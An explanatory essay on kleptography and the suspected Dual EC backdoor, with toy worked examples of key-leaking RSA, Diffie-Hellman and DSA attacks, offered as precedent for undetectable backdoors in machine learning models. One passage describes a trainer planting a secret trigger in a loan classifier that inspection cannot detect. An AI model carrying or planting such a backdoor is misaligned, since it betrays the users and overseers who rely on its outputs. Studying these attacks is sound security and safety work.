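# Kleptography and backdoored cryptographic standards as precedent for undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

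## What is a backdoor that only its maker can use?

A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's protections. The simplest kind is a secret password that a programmer leaves in the code, and it works for anyone who finds it. Since the 1990s cryptographers have known how to build an asymmetric backdoor, which only the holder of a secret key can use, even if everyone else learns exactly how it works. Young and Yung (1996) opened the study of such backdoors in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* and named it kleptography. Yung defines it in his lecture slides, *Kleptography*, as the study of "stealing information securely (exclusively), efficiently and subliminally (unnoticeably)".

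Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator whose design has room for such a backdoor. It became an international standard, adopted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other standards bodies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that cryptographic techniques can also hide backdoors in machine learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Both kinds of backdoor use a few ideas from public-key cryptography.

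### Keys, logarithms and signatures

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which one of them sent by a safe route such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed giving each person two keys, one for enciphering and one for deciphering, such that computing the deciphering key from the enciphering key is infeasible. "Infeasible" means that unlimited computing power would complete the computation, but it is too large to carry out in practice. The owner publishes the enciphering key in a directory and keeps the deciphering key private, so anyone can send her a message that only she can read.

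A public key is only useful if some calculation is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Diffie and Hellman found one in arithmetic with remainders. Given a large prime number p and a smaller number g, it is quick to raise g to a power x and keep the remainder after division by p. Repeated squaring makes this quick even when x is enormous. For example, g^18 takes five multiplications instead of seventeen. The hard direction, finding x from the remainder, is called the discrete logarithm problem. With p = 17 and g = 3, the successive powers leave the remainders 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16 and so on. These follow no visible order, so it is hard to guess from the remainder 11 that the exponent was 7.

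For a prime that small, anyone can write out the whole table. For a prime of 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that the forward calculation needs at most 400 multiplications, while the best method they knew for the reverse needs about 2^100 operations, or roughly 10^30. Mathematicians have since found faster methods, and practical systems use much larger primes, but the reverse calculation is still far harder than the forward one. Nobody has proved that it has to be, so the security of these systems depends on the fact that many people have looked for a method fast enough to break them and failed to find one.

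The same arithmetic lets two strangers agree on a key while others listen. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a. Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret, and both get g^(ab). In the small example, if a is 5 and b is 7, Alice sends 5, Bob sends 11, and both get 10. With a large prime, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no known practical way to compute the shared number without first solving a discrete logarithm.

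The same problem can be posed on elliptic curves. Such a curve is the set of points whose coordinates satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, again with remainders modulo a prime, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding d copies of a point Q gives another point, dQ, which repeated doubling makes fast to compute. Recovering d from Q and dQ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On well-chosen curves, it resists the methods that work against ordinary remainders, so shorter numbers give the same security. Someone who picks d and then publishes Q and P = dQ knows the number that links the two points, while others cannot work it out from the points alone.

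Public-key cryptography also allows digital signatures. The owner signs a message with her private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only she could have produced it. Diffie and Hellman had in mind a stockbroker who forges a client's order, or a client who disowns a real order after losing money on it. The stricter modern definition, which Goldwasser and colleagues use, requires that a forger who has collected valid signatures on many messages of his choosing still cannot sign a new one. A program that contains a public verification key can therefore check for a signature that no one could produce from reading the program.

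### Random numbers with a hidden state

Private keys start out as random numbers, so the source of those numbers is a tempting target for tampering. Computers mostly use pseudorandom generators, algorithms that compute pseudorandom numbers "starting from some random input" (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*). Cryptographers call that input the seed. After seeding, the generator keeps a hidden number, its state, and at each step uses it to compute both an output and the next state.

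Many protocols send random numbers unencrypted, so some of a generator's outputs become public. Its state must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can run the same algorithm and predict every later output, including the ones that users turn into keys. A sound generator must therefore make it infeasible to work back from outputs to state. Diffie and Hellman observed that a good generator is "almost by definition" a one-way function, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Bernstein and colleagues describe a long-standing suspicion that the designer of Dual EC could have chosen its parameters to make all its output predictable to the designer.

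### From master password to asymmetric backdoor

Diffie and Hellman also discussed how to protect the list of passwords on a shared computer. Anyone who reads the list can log in as any user. They described a solution, which they credited to Roger Needham, in which the computer stores f(password) instead of the password, where f is a one-way function. At each login, the computer applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the list can't log in with the stored values.

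An asymmetric backdoor uses this remedy to benefit the attacker. A manufacturer that wants to read the traffic of every device it sells could fix the generator's seed in advance and record it. Yung explains that this fails because every customer receives the same program, so an engineer who takes one copy apart can find the seed and compute the "random" numbers of all the others. The manufacturer can instead put only its public key in the program, which uses the key to encrypt each user's secrets into outputs that look normal. An engineer who takes this device apart learns that an attack is under way but still cannot read the users' secrets.

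Yung calls this property exclusivity. It matters most to an organisation that wants to spy without giving its rivals the same access, since any intruder can exploit an ordinary weakness. In a comment reproduced in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, said it was highly likely that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the Dual EC standard to leak users' key information to itself "and to no one else". Exclusivity depends on the holder keeping the key secret, because a thief who copies it gains the same access.

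Backdoors of this kind also exist in practice. In March 2024, engineers found hidden code in XZ Utils, a compression package common on Linux systems. Filippo Valsorda's preliminary analysis, reposted by Patrakov (2024) in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, concluded that the code would run only commands whose signature matched one fixed public key. Valsorda added that the discovery looked like luck.

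### When a tampered output looks normal

Exclusivity protects the attacker after someone has found the backdoor. Whether anyone finds it is a separate matter, and cryptographers treat it with the notion of computational indistinguishability. Let H be the distribution of outputs from honest devices and T the distribution from tampered ones, both for keys of some size n. An auditor runs an algorithm A on a sample, and A returns 1 if it judges the sample suspicious. The auditor's advantage is

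|Pr[A(sample from H) = 1] − Pr[A(sample from T) = 1]|.

The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient algorithm A. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. An auditor's test that flags 30 per cent of tampered devices and 30 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of zero.

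Under this definition, someone with unlimited computing power might still tell the two distributions apart. Proofs that two distributions meet the definition usually assume that some problem, such as computing discrete logarithms, is hard. The definition also requires a reference distribution, H, of what honest parties running the agreed procedure would have produced. Auditors have to know H before they can check whether a suspect product departs from it.

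### What the inspector can see

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on the inspector's access. A tamper-resistant smart card allows only black-box access, so its owner can feed in messages and collect signatures but cannot read the program that makes them. White-box access means having the full description, such as the card's source code. Yung promises the attacker indistinguishability only under black-box access, since an engineer who reads the code will find the embedded public key. Dual EC was harder to inspect. NIST published the whole algorithm, including the two points P and Q, but a reader of the specification still could not tell whether anyone knew the number d that connects them.

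For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. A bank with black-box access can submit applications and read the answers. With white-box access, it also has the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If Snoogle has planted a backdoor, it can use its key to get any application approved by making a small change called a trigger, which alters a few bits, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank's accuracy tests on ordinary applications will miss the backdoor, because triggers almost never occur in them by accident.

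Ordinary models have weak spots too. Researchers call them adversarial examples: inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer. Anyone may find and exploit those, whereas Snoogle's trigger requires Snoogle's key. One construction in the 2022 paper works on any model and defeats black-box inspection. Another works only for certain simple training methods but withstands white-box inspection as well. (Research on attacks against models often uses "black-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the terms to the inspector, and that is the sense that matters for detection.)

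### Possible, held, used

It takes different kinds of evidence to show that a system could contain a backdoor, that someone holds the key to it, and that someone has used it.

Outsiders can often determine mathematically from a published design whether a backdoor is possible. Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson did this for Dual EC in 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, they showed that anyone who knew the number linking the generator's points P and Q could predict its output. They confirmed this by experiment with a constant they generated themselves, but they did not have the number for NIST's constant. Such a number always exists on the curves used, and they did not know whether the designer knew it. On a slide headed "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING", they said they were not accusing NIST of putting a back door there on purpose.

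The published constants would look alike whether the designer drew both points at random or kept d, so further study of them is unlikely to show if someone holds the key. Documents or testimony might show it. A convincing public derivation of the points could also clear the designer, but Shumow and Ferguson noted that the standard did not describe how Q was chosen.

Proving that someone has used a backdoor is even harder, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic and read it elsewhere, leaving no trace on the victim's machine. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, which discusses the NSA and Dual EC, the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that investigators never really get absolute proof in such cases, because some innocent or coincidental explanation could always fit. Proof of use would settle the other two questions as well, since nobody can use a backdoor without its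 key. But showing that a backdoor is possible doesn't prove that anyone holds its key, or that a key holder has ever used it.

### Why compare the two fields

The comparison between cryptography and machine learning comes from the 2022 paper itself. In a short paragraph on related work, Goldwasser and colleagues call Young and Yung's 1997 follow-up paper "prescient" for using cryptography to plant backdoors in cryptographic systems, much as they use it to plant them in models. They also describe the "discovery" of Dual EC's backdoor as a consequence of the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, but they cite Shumow and Ferguson's work, which came six years before the leaks and claimed only that a backdoor was possible. The paragraph is background, and none of the paper's proofs depend on it. The comparison is useful because the proofs establish that a malicious trainer could hide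 a backdoor, under stated assumptions, but offer no case of anyone doing so. Dual EC was a real standard in real products, which experts suspected and institutions kept in use.

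## How can a device leak its owner's private key through outputs that look normal?

A signature or public key must follow a fixed format, but the device that generates it is also supposed to pick some numbers at random, and nobody outside can check how it picked them. A dishonest manufacturer can hide a message in those choices. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories worked out how to do this in the early 1980s, more than ten years before Young and Yung showed how to use the idea to steal keys.

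### Simmons's subliminal channel

Simmons imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden will pass on their letters only if he can read them in full, so the prisoners have to hide a message in a letter he approves. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to proposed systems for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. The country hosting the monitoring equipment would want to decipher every message to make sure it contained only the agreed data.

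Simmons's simplest example of what he called a subliminal channel carries one bit. Suppose the sender secretly has two enciphering keys, and the same public key correctly deciphers messages made with either. The host deciphers a message and finds what he expected. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, can also tell which one the sender used and reads that as a 0 or a 1.

Digital signatures have room for much longer messages. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a private key x and picks a new random number k for each message m. The signature consists of r = g^k mod p and a number s that satisfies

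m = xr + ks (mod p − 1).

A signer can put a secret message in place of k, and the signature will still pass every check. Someone who knows x can solve the equation for k and read the message. No one else can recover k, and they would assume it is a random number. Simmons found that the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

However, the receiver must already hold the signer's private key, so a thief cannot use this channel to steal it. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can also solve the same equation for x, the private key, and Young and Yung later based an attack on this.

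### Sealed chips

In the 1990s the US government gave cryptographers a practical reason to worry about dishonest devices. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more private while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The programme relied on the NSA-designed Clipper chip, which encrypted each call and sent a Law Enforcement Access Field with it. Officials with legal authority could use this field to recover the call's key. Doing so required another key built into the chip, and MIT CSAIL's lecture slide *Clipper* explains that two government agencies would each hold half of it. A related chip, Capstone, handled computer data.

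The government announced this access, so Clipper was not a hidden backdoor, but buyers could not check what else the chip did. Both the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and the method for creating the access field were secret. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) says that they are "referenced, but not specified". The chips had to be tamperproof to keep the algorithm secret. NIST did commission outside experts to review Skipjack, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, records that their interim report of July 1993 supported the proposal, but others could not verify their findings.

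Clipper failed commercially. According to Crypto Museum, AT&T made the only telephone encryptor based on it, and in 1994 AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that tampered software could use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. NIST withdrew the standard in 2015.

In *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, Young and Yung give Capstone, a sealed chip, as an example of hardware that could leak its users' keys through their signatures without the users noticing. They do not claim that it did.

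### What counts as a SETUP

Young and Yung called their mechanism a SETUP, short for "Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection". The definition starts with a cryptosystem C whose specification is public but whose implementation the user cannot inspect. The attacker replaces C with a modified version C′ that meets six conditions:

1. C′ takes the inputs that the public specification describes.
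2. C′ runs efficiently and contains the attacker's public encryption function E.
3. C′ does not contain the attacker's private decryption function D, which only the attacker knows.
4. The outputs of C′ fit the public specification, but they also contain bits of the user's secret key that the attacker can easily extract.
5. Nobody except the attacker can efficiently tell the outputs of C′ from those of C.
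6. Someone who discovers the attack and takes the device apart still cannot work out users' past or future keys.

The device therefore works normally with honest devices and passes tests of its outputs, which are compared with the output distribution of the honest system C. Yung adds in his slides that, given enough public outputs, the attacker must be able to recover at least one secret with overwhelming probability.

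A mechanism that meets all six conditions is a regular SETUP. In a weak SETUP, the device's owner can detect the tampering using her private key, but outsiders cannot. In a strong SETUP, even users who take the device apart and study it fully between uses cannot compute the keys it made before or will make later. If the device tampers with only some of its later keys, they cannot tell which ones.

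Young and Yung also measure how fast a device leaks. A SETUP with (m, n) leakage gives away m secrets over n outputs, so a device with (1, 2) leakage gives away one secret for every two outputs.

### Hiding a prime in an RSA key

An RSA public key consists of an exponent e, often 3 or 65,537, and a large number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor n can compute the private key. A device without a backdoor picks both primes at random.

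Yung's slides describe an early version of the attack for a 2048-bit n. The tampered device contains the attacker's own RSA public key, whose modulus, here called M, has 1024 bits. The device also uses a hash function H, a one-way function that scrambles its input into a number of fixed size. It makes a key as follows:

1. It picks a random 1024-bit number s and computes p = H(s). If p is not prime, it tries another s.
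2. It encrypts s under the attacker's public key, which gives c = s^e mod M.
3. It writes 1024 random bits after c to make a 2048-bit number, and divides that number by p. The quotient is q, and the remainder is r. If q is not prime, the device starts again.
4. It publishes n = pq.

Primes are common enough among numbers of this size for the retries to succeed. The published n equals the 2048-bit number minus r. Because r is smaller than p, subtracting it changes the lower half of the number but alters the upper half by at most one, through a borrow. The upper half of the public key therefore contains the encrypted s, which anyone can see but only the attacker can decrypt.

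To recover the private key, the attacker copies the upper half of n and calls it u. He decrypts both u and u + 1, in case there was a borrow, and applies H to each result. One of the two hashes is p, and dividing n by p gives q.

This example uses decimal digits instead of bits. The attacker's modulus is 55, with public exponent 3 and private exponent 7, and a toy hash doubles its input and adds one. The device picks s = 26 and hashes it to get the prime p = 53. It encrypts 26 as 26³ mod 55 = 31, appends the random digits 40, and divides 3140 by 53. The quotient is 59, which is prime, and the remainder is 13. The device publishes n = 53 × 59 = 3127. The attacker takes 31 from the first two digits of n, computes 31^7 mod 55 = 26, hashes it to get 53, and divides 3127 by 53 to get 59.

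The owner's key is made from two primes of the right size, and it encrypts and decrypts correctly. The simple protocols that owners use to prove their keys are valid do not reveal the attack. Yung notes that how the owner pads or encrypts messages does not matter, since the attacker has the private key.

In this version, the attacker's modulus M has to fit into half of n, so it has only 1024 bits when the users' keys have 2048. Anyone who found M in the device and factored it could recover every customer's key. Young and Yung's later versions replace the inner RSA encryption with a key exchange on elliptic curves, which gives similar security with much shorter numbers. They use a pair of related curves so that the hidden value looks like uniformly random bits.

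Such attacks can also be built into hardware. *Stealthy Opaque Predicates in Hardware* (2019) describes an RSA circuit with a simpler backdoor that needs no extra modules, including for hashing. Unlike Yung's version, it works only when the device chooses e at random. The researchers also disguised the attacker's public key within the circuit to make it harder to find for an engineer who opens the chip.

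### Linking two Diffie-Hellman exchanges

A device can easily hide data in an RSA key, because it can fix about half the bits of n and still produce a valid key. But a Diffie-Hellman device sends only g^c for a random exponent c, and Simmons had noted that this leaves no subliminal channel of useful size. Yung replies in his slides, "If there isn't one create one". He and Young created a channel by linking one exchange to the next.

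In the simplified form, the attacker picks a private number X and builds Y = g^X mod p into Alice's device. For the first exchange, the device picks a random exponent c1, sends g^c1 to Bob as usual, and keeps c1 in memory. For the next exchange, it computes c2 = H(Y^c1) instead of picking a new random exponent, and sends g^c2.

The eavesdropping attacker raises the first message, g^c1, to the power X, which gives the same number as Y^c1. He applies H to get c2, and can then compute the key of the second exchange just as Alice's device does. In effect, the device has run a third Diffie-Hellman exchange with the attacker, using the message it was already sending to Bob as its half and the Y stored in its memory as the attacker's half.

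With p = 23 and g = 2, the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents only matter modulo 11. The attacker picks X = 3 and builds Y = 2³ = 8 into the device.

- In the first exchange, the device picks c1 = 6 and sends 2^6 mod 23 = 18.
- The device computes 8^6 mod 23 = 13. The attacker, who has seen only the 18, computes 18³ mod 23 and also gets 13.
- With a toy hash that takes the remainder modulo 11, both find c2 = 2.
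- In the second exchange, the device sends 2² = 4. If Bob's secret is 5, he sends 2^5 mod 23 = 9, and he and Alice share the key 9² mod 23 = 12. The attacker knows that the exponent is 2, so he computes the same 12.

Alice and Bob see the numbers 18 and 4, either of which an honest device could have sent.

This is (1, 2) leakage, but the device can also compute c3 = H(Y^c2), then c4 from c3, and so on. This chain leaks every key except the first. Yung points out that the suspected backdoor in Dual EC follows the same logic.

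Young and Yung's full version replaces Y^c1 with a more complicated number:

z = g^(c1 − Wt) · Y^(−a·c1 − b) mod p.

Here a, b and the odd number W are constants in the device, and a coin toss sets t to 0 or 1. The next exponent is c2 = H(z). The attacker can compute z from the first message for both values of t, and keeps the z that matches the second message.

The coin toss removes a statistical clue. When the powers of g include every number from 1 to p − 1, the even powers are squares modulo p and the odd powers are not, and a quick test can distinguish them. In the simplified version, someone who knew Y could tell from Alice's first message whether the hidden number was a square and rule out half the possibilities. Adding an odd amount to the exponent half the time makes the test useless. The toy example has no such clue because all the powers of 2 modulo 23 are squares. Young and Yung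 also put conditions on the constants so that c2 can take any value an honest exponent could.

The other additions hide the attack from the device's owner. H now depends on a secret seed inside the device, and Young and Yung describe a and b as an extra precaution. They matter most for signatures, where the owner can find out which random numbers her device used.

### From random numbers to the signing key

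The trick that exposes individual conversations in a Diffie-Hellman attack exposes the owner's permanent private key when it is applied to signatures. Young and Yung's main target was the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard used in Capstone. Many people believed DSA's designers had made it hard to misuse for secret communication, and the subliminal channel that Simmons found in it carried only about 14 bits per signature.

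DSA works with a large prime p and a smaller prime q, which had 160 bits at the time. To sign a message with hash value h, the device picks a random k and computes

r = (g^k mod p) mod q and s = (h + xr)/k mod q.

The attacker needs the full value of g^k mod p, but r contains only its remainder modulo q. Young and Yung noticed that anyone who verifies a signature computes the full value. The attacker verifies the first signature to get g^k1 mod p, then uses his private key X to find k2, the random number used in the second signature. He can then put k2 into the equation that defines s and solve for the owner's private key x.

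The numbers from the Diffie-Hellman example work here too, with q = 11. Suppose the owner's private key is x = 5 and the second message has the hash value 3. The device uses k = 2, so r = 4 and s = (3 + 5 × 4)/2 mod 11 = 6. The attacker, who knows that k is 2, computes x = (6 × 2 − 3)/4 mod 11 = 5 and can now sign anything in the owner's name.

Two signatures from a backdoored device are enough to leak its 160-bit private key, and Young and Yung showed how to send another 160 bits of arbitrary data in the same pair. *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* (2015) applies the SETUP definition to Bitcoin wallets, which sign payments. An attacker would not need to intercept these signatures, because Bitcoin publishes them.

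Signatures also show why the grades of SETUP matter. An owner who knows x can solve for every k her device has used. In Young and Yung's 1996 attack on ElGamal signatures, the device computed each new k directly as Y raised to the power of the previous k. An owner who compared successive values could calculate the same Y each time and would conclude that it was someone's public key, so the attack was a weak SETUP. Hashing the value with a secret seed hides the pattern from the owner, which makes the SETUP regular. It is still not strong, because an owner who extracted the seed and the constants could check for the pattern. ElGamal encryption does allow a strong SETUP, because no known efficient method recovers k from a ciphertext, even with the private key. Young and Yung left open whether a strong SETUP exists for ElGamal signatures.

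### What an engineer finds inside

Suppose an engineer opens a device that runs the simplified Diffie-Hellman attack. She finds the code and the attacker's public key, Y = 8, so she knows what the device is doing. She then sees the message 18 in another customer's traffic. To find that customer's next exponent, she needs the number given by either 18^X or 8^c1, but the attacker has X and c1 is in the other customer's device. With a realistic prime, finding that number without either secret means solving the same problem that protects honest Diffie-Hellman exchanges.

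The device she has opened is less well protected, because its memory still holds c1 = 6. She can use that and Y to compute 13 and then c2 = 2. Yung accepts that in the simplified attack, an intruder who reads the stored number may learn one shared key. Chaining makes this loss worse, since each exponent leads to the next. The device should also erase old exponents, or the engineer can recover past keys.

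Her discovery lets users replace their devices, but an attacker who has recorded their earlier traffic can still decrypt it.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker first has to get the altered algorithm into the device, which is easy for its manufacturer or whoever specifies the algorithm. He also has to see the device's outputs. For the RSA attack, he needs to see only a public key, while for the Diffie-Hellman attack, he has to listen to the exchanges.

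The Diffie-Hellman attack also needs memory that survives from one run to the next. Yung considers such memory typical of hardware devices, but it can reveal the attack. If someone repeatedly restores the device in the example to its state just after the first exchange, it will send 4 again each time, while an honest device would pick a new number. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) recounts that later work strengthened earlier results by requiring attacks that store nothing between runs.

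The device mainly needs freedom in its random choices, and newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers still allows plenty. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) reports large hidden channels in ML-DSA, a recent NIST signature standard. As in Simmons's ElGamal channel, the receiver needs part of the signer's secret key. A participant in the NIST forum thread *ML-KEM / ML-DSA expanded key formats and trapdoors* suggests limiting this freedom in key generation by keeping each private key's random seed, so that an independent module can recompute the public key and compare. A dishonest device could still choose a bad seed, but the participant considers that a weaker attack.

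### How researchers define these attacks now

Yung recalls that early critics dismissed kleptography as theory, arguing that attackers already had enough easy methods. Interest revived after the Snowden leaks, and in 2014 Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway formally modeled what they called algorithm substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces an honest implementation with a subverted one. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo (2024) explain in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption* that the formal definitions cover the user's ability to notice the replacement and the attacker's ability to learn about the encrypted messages.

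Yeh's survey of kleptographic attacks, *SoK* (2025), treats traditional kleptography and algorithm substitution as two branches of one field. In both, the attacker embeds a covert capability in an implementation that appears to work normally. Yeh proposes a definition of algorithm substitution that covers every goal an attacker might have, and classifies earlier attacks as strong or weak based on their structure and how hard they are to detect. Young and Yung's definition is narrower because it requires a SETUP to contain the attacker's public key and leak the user's secrets.

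Some recent attacks do not involve a user's secret. *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) studies how hash functions and signature-verification programs can be subverted. These algorithms hold no secret key for an attacker to steal, but other systems rely on their outputs.

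## How does the Dual EC back door work, and could it be used against real software?

Young and Yung's attacks require someone to tamper with a device, whereas the suspected backdoor in Dual EC lies in two constants that NIST published as part of the algorithm. A programmer who follows the standard exactly therefore builds the suspected backdoor into the product.

An eavesdropper who holds the key still has to see enough of the generator's output to use it, and how much he sees depends on the software around the generator. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) measured how long the attack took against four real software libraries. It took from about a second to several hours on a small cluster of computers, and longer in some cases.

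### From one output to the next state

Dual EC works with two fixed points, P and Q, on a standard elliptic curve, usually one called P-256. Its state s is a 256-bit number. Writing x(...) for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator computes two things from each state:

- the output, which is x(sQ) without its top 16 bits
- the next state, s′ = x(sP).

Each step yields 240 bits, or 30 bytes. If a program asks for more, the generator takes another step and discards any bytes left over at the end.

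Someone who sees the output has no known practical way to find s, because that would mean solving an elliptic-curve discrete logarithm. Without s, he cannot compute sP either. But suppose the attacker knows the trapdoor number d, for which P = dQ. Leaving aside the 16 missing bits for now, he can do the following:

1. He puts the output into the curve's equation as x and solves for y. This gives him the point R = sQ.
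2. He multiplies R by d. Since dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, he now has sP.
3. He takes the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state.
4. He runs the public algorithm from that state and gets every later output.

Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in 2007. It works like Young and Yung's hidden Diffie-Hellman exchange, with P as the attacker's public key and the output as the generator's message to him. The attacker learns the next state but not s, so he can predict later outputs but cannot recover earlier ones.

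### A small example

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders modulo 17, has 19 points if we count the "point at infinity" that serves as zero. Let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). The first nine multiples of Q are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kQ | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

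The next nine are the same points in reverse order, with y replaced by −y. For example, 9Q is (7, 6), so 10Q is (7, 11), because −6 equals 11 modulo 17. 19Q is zero, and then the cycle starts again.

Suppose the generator is in state 5 and drops no bits. Its output is x(5Q) = 9. Its next state is x(5P) = 3, because 5P = 15Q is the mirror image of 4Q. Its next output is x(3Q) = 10.

The attacker sees only the 9. He computes 9³ + 2 × 9 + 2 = 749, which is 1 modulo 17. The square roots of 1 are 1 and 16, so the point is either (9, 1) or (9, 16). If he picks (9, 16), doubling it gives (7, 11), and adding (9, 16) to that gives (3, 16). He reads off the state 3 and predicts the output 10. The same method gives him the next two outputs, 0 and 16.

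If he picks (9, 1) instead, tripling it gives (3, 1), which has the same x-coordinate. The x-coordinates always match because the two candidates are R and −R, and multiplying −R by d gives −(dR), the mirror image of dR. The generator uses only x-coordinates, so the attacker can choose either point.

An outsider can find d = 3 here by looking for P in the table, but P-256 has about 2^256 points, far too many to list.

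### The missing bits

The real generator drops 16 bits, so the attacker must try up to 2^16 = 65,536 values for them. For about half of these, x³ + ax + b has no square root, so there is no corresponding point on the curve. That leaves about 2^15 candidate points, each of which gives one possible next state. The attacker runs each state forward and keeps the one whose output matches the generator's next output. In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output (one full block and two bytes of the next) were always enough to identify the state.

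Recovering the generator's state takes little computing power. In December 2013, Aris Adamantiadis published demonstration code that recovers it from a 30-byte output. Checkoway and colleagues timed his code at 18.5 seconds on a single processor core, and their own version took 3.7 seconds.

A designer can set up the trapdoor even if P is already fixed, by choosing a number e and publishing Q = eP. *The basic back door*, a page on Project Bullrun's website of Dual EC research, explains that d is then easy to compute, because it is the inverse of e modulo the number of points. In the example, e is 13, since 3 × 13 = 39 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. In NIST's standard, P was the curve's usual generator, so attention fell on Q.

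The attack takes little computation because the generator outputs nearly all the bits of x(sQ). Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half the bits, which on P-256 would leave the attacker 2^128 possibilities to check. They also suggested using a new random Q for each copy of the generator. But NIST's standard fixed the number of output bits, and products that needed federal certification had to use the published points.

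### How extra input blocked the attack

NIST let programs mix extra data, such as the current time or fresh randomness, into the generator with each request. The generator hashes this additional input and combines the hash h with its state using XOR. XOR (written ⊕) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. In the first version of the standard, from June 2006, the state after s was therefore x((s ⊕ h)P) instead of x(sP).

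The attacker can still compute sP from an output, but the generator has multiplied P by s ⊕ h instead. Even if he knows h, he has no obvious way to get from sP to (s ⊕ h)P. Adding hP to sP gives (s + h)P, but XOR is not addition. Where h has a 1, XOR adds the value of that bit to s if s has a 0 there, and subtracts it if s has a 1. The attacker would have to guess each of those bits of s, about 128 in total for a typical 256-bit hash.

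Suppose the generator in the example outputs 9 from state 5, and the next additional input has the hash 4. In binary, 5 is 101 and 4 is 100, so 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The next state is x(1P) = 10, and the next output is x(10Q) = 7. The attacker has 5P and knows that the hash is 4. If he adds 4P, he gets 9P and a wrong prediction. Subtracting 4P would give him the correct point, 1P, but he can't know to subtract without knowing the state.

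This protection was incomplete because the generator mixes in the additional input only once, at the start of each request. If a program asks for more than 30 bytes at a time, the attacker can use the first block to find the state behind the second. He then only has to guess the inputs to later requests. But for programs that made short requests and always supplied additional input, Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* concludes that the 2006 version stopped the backdoor from working.

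### The step NIST added in 2007

In March 2007 NIST added a step at the end of each request. After producing its last output from s, the generator replaces s with x(sP) before mixing in the additional input for the next request. The attacker can compute x(sP) from the output, as in the basic attack. If he can also guess the additional input, he XORs its hash into x(sP) and continues.

In the example, the generator now moves from state 5 to state 3 right after it outputs 9. It then XORs 3 (binary 011) with the hash 4 (binary 100) to get 7 (binary 111). The next state is x(7P) = 6, and the output is x(6Q) = 16. The attacker found state 3 by tripling a point, and if he knows the hash, he can also compute the output 16. In both versions, he still can't predict the output if he can't guess the input.

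For years no outsider seems to have remarked on the change. Tanja Lange noticed it in January 2014. Matthew Green and Stephen Checkoway had already seen that the backdoor relied on this step, but had not realised that NIST had added it later. The standard's diagram still showed the generator without the step.

NIST's official reason for the extra step was "backtracking resistance", which means that an attacker who steals the generator's current state can't use it to recover earlier random numbers. In the 2006 version, s stayed in memory after the generator had used it, so an attacker who stole it could compute x(sQ) and learn the latest output. With the extra step, the generator replaces s after producing the output, so the old value is no longer there to steal.

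Bernstein and colleagues reply that the problem was small and had a better solution. The thief could learn only one earlier number, because each state is a one-way function of the previous one, and that number was no longer exposed after the next request. The designers could have achieved full backtracking resistance by having the generator produce its output first, then mix in the next input and update the state. Project Bullrun calculates that this design would also have been 1.5 times as efficient as the 2007 version for one-block requests. The backdoor would have stayed broken for programs that used additional input.

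Project Bullrun adds that an attacker who can read the generator's state can probably also read long-term keys. NIST's certification rules also required self-tests that keep the previous state in memory, which defeats the purpose of the change.

These are good reasons to doubt that backtracking resistance required this particular step, but they do not show why NIST chose it. Project Bullrun calls the intent unclear. It offers the theory that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST, unaware of the backdoor, added that feature to match its other generators, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to make the 2007 change.

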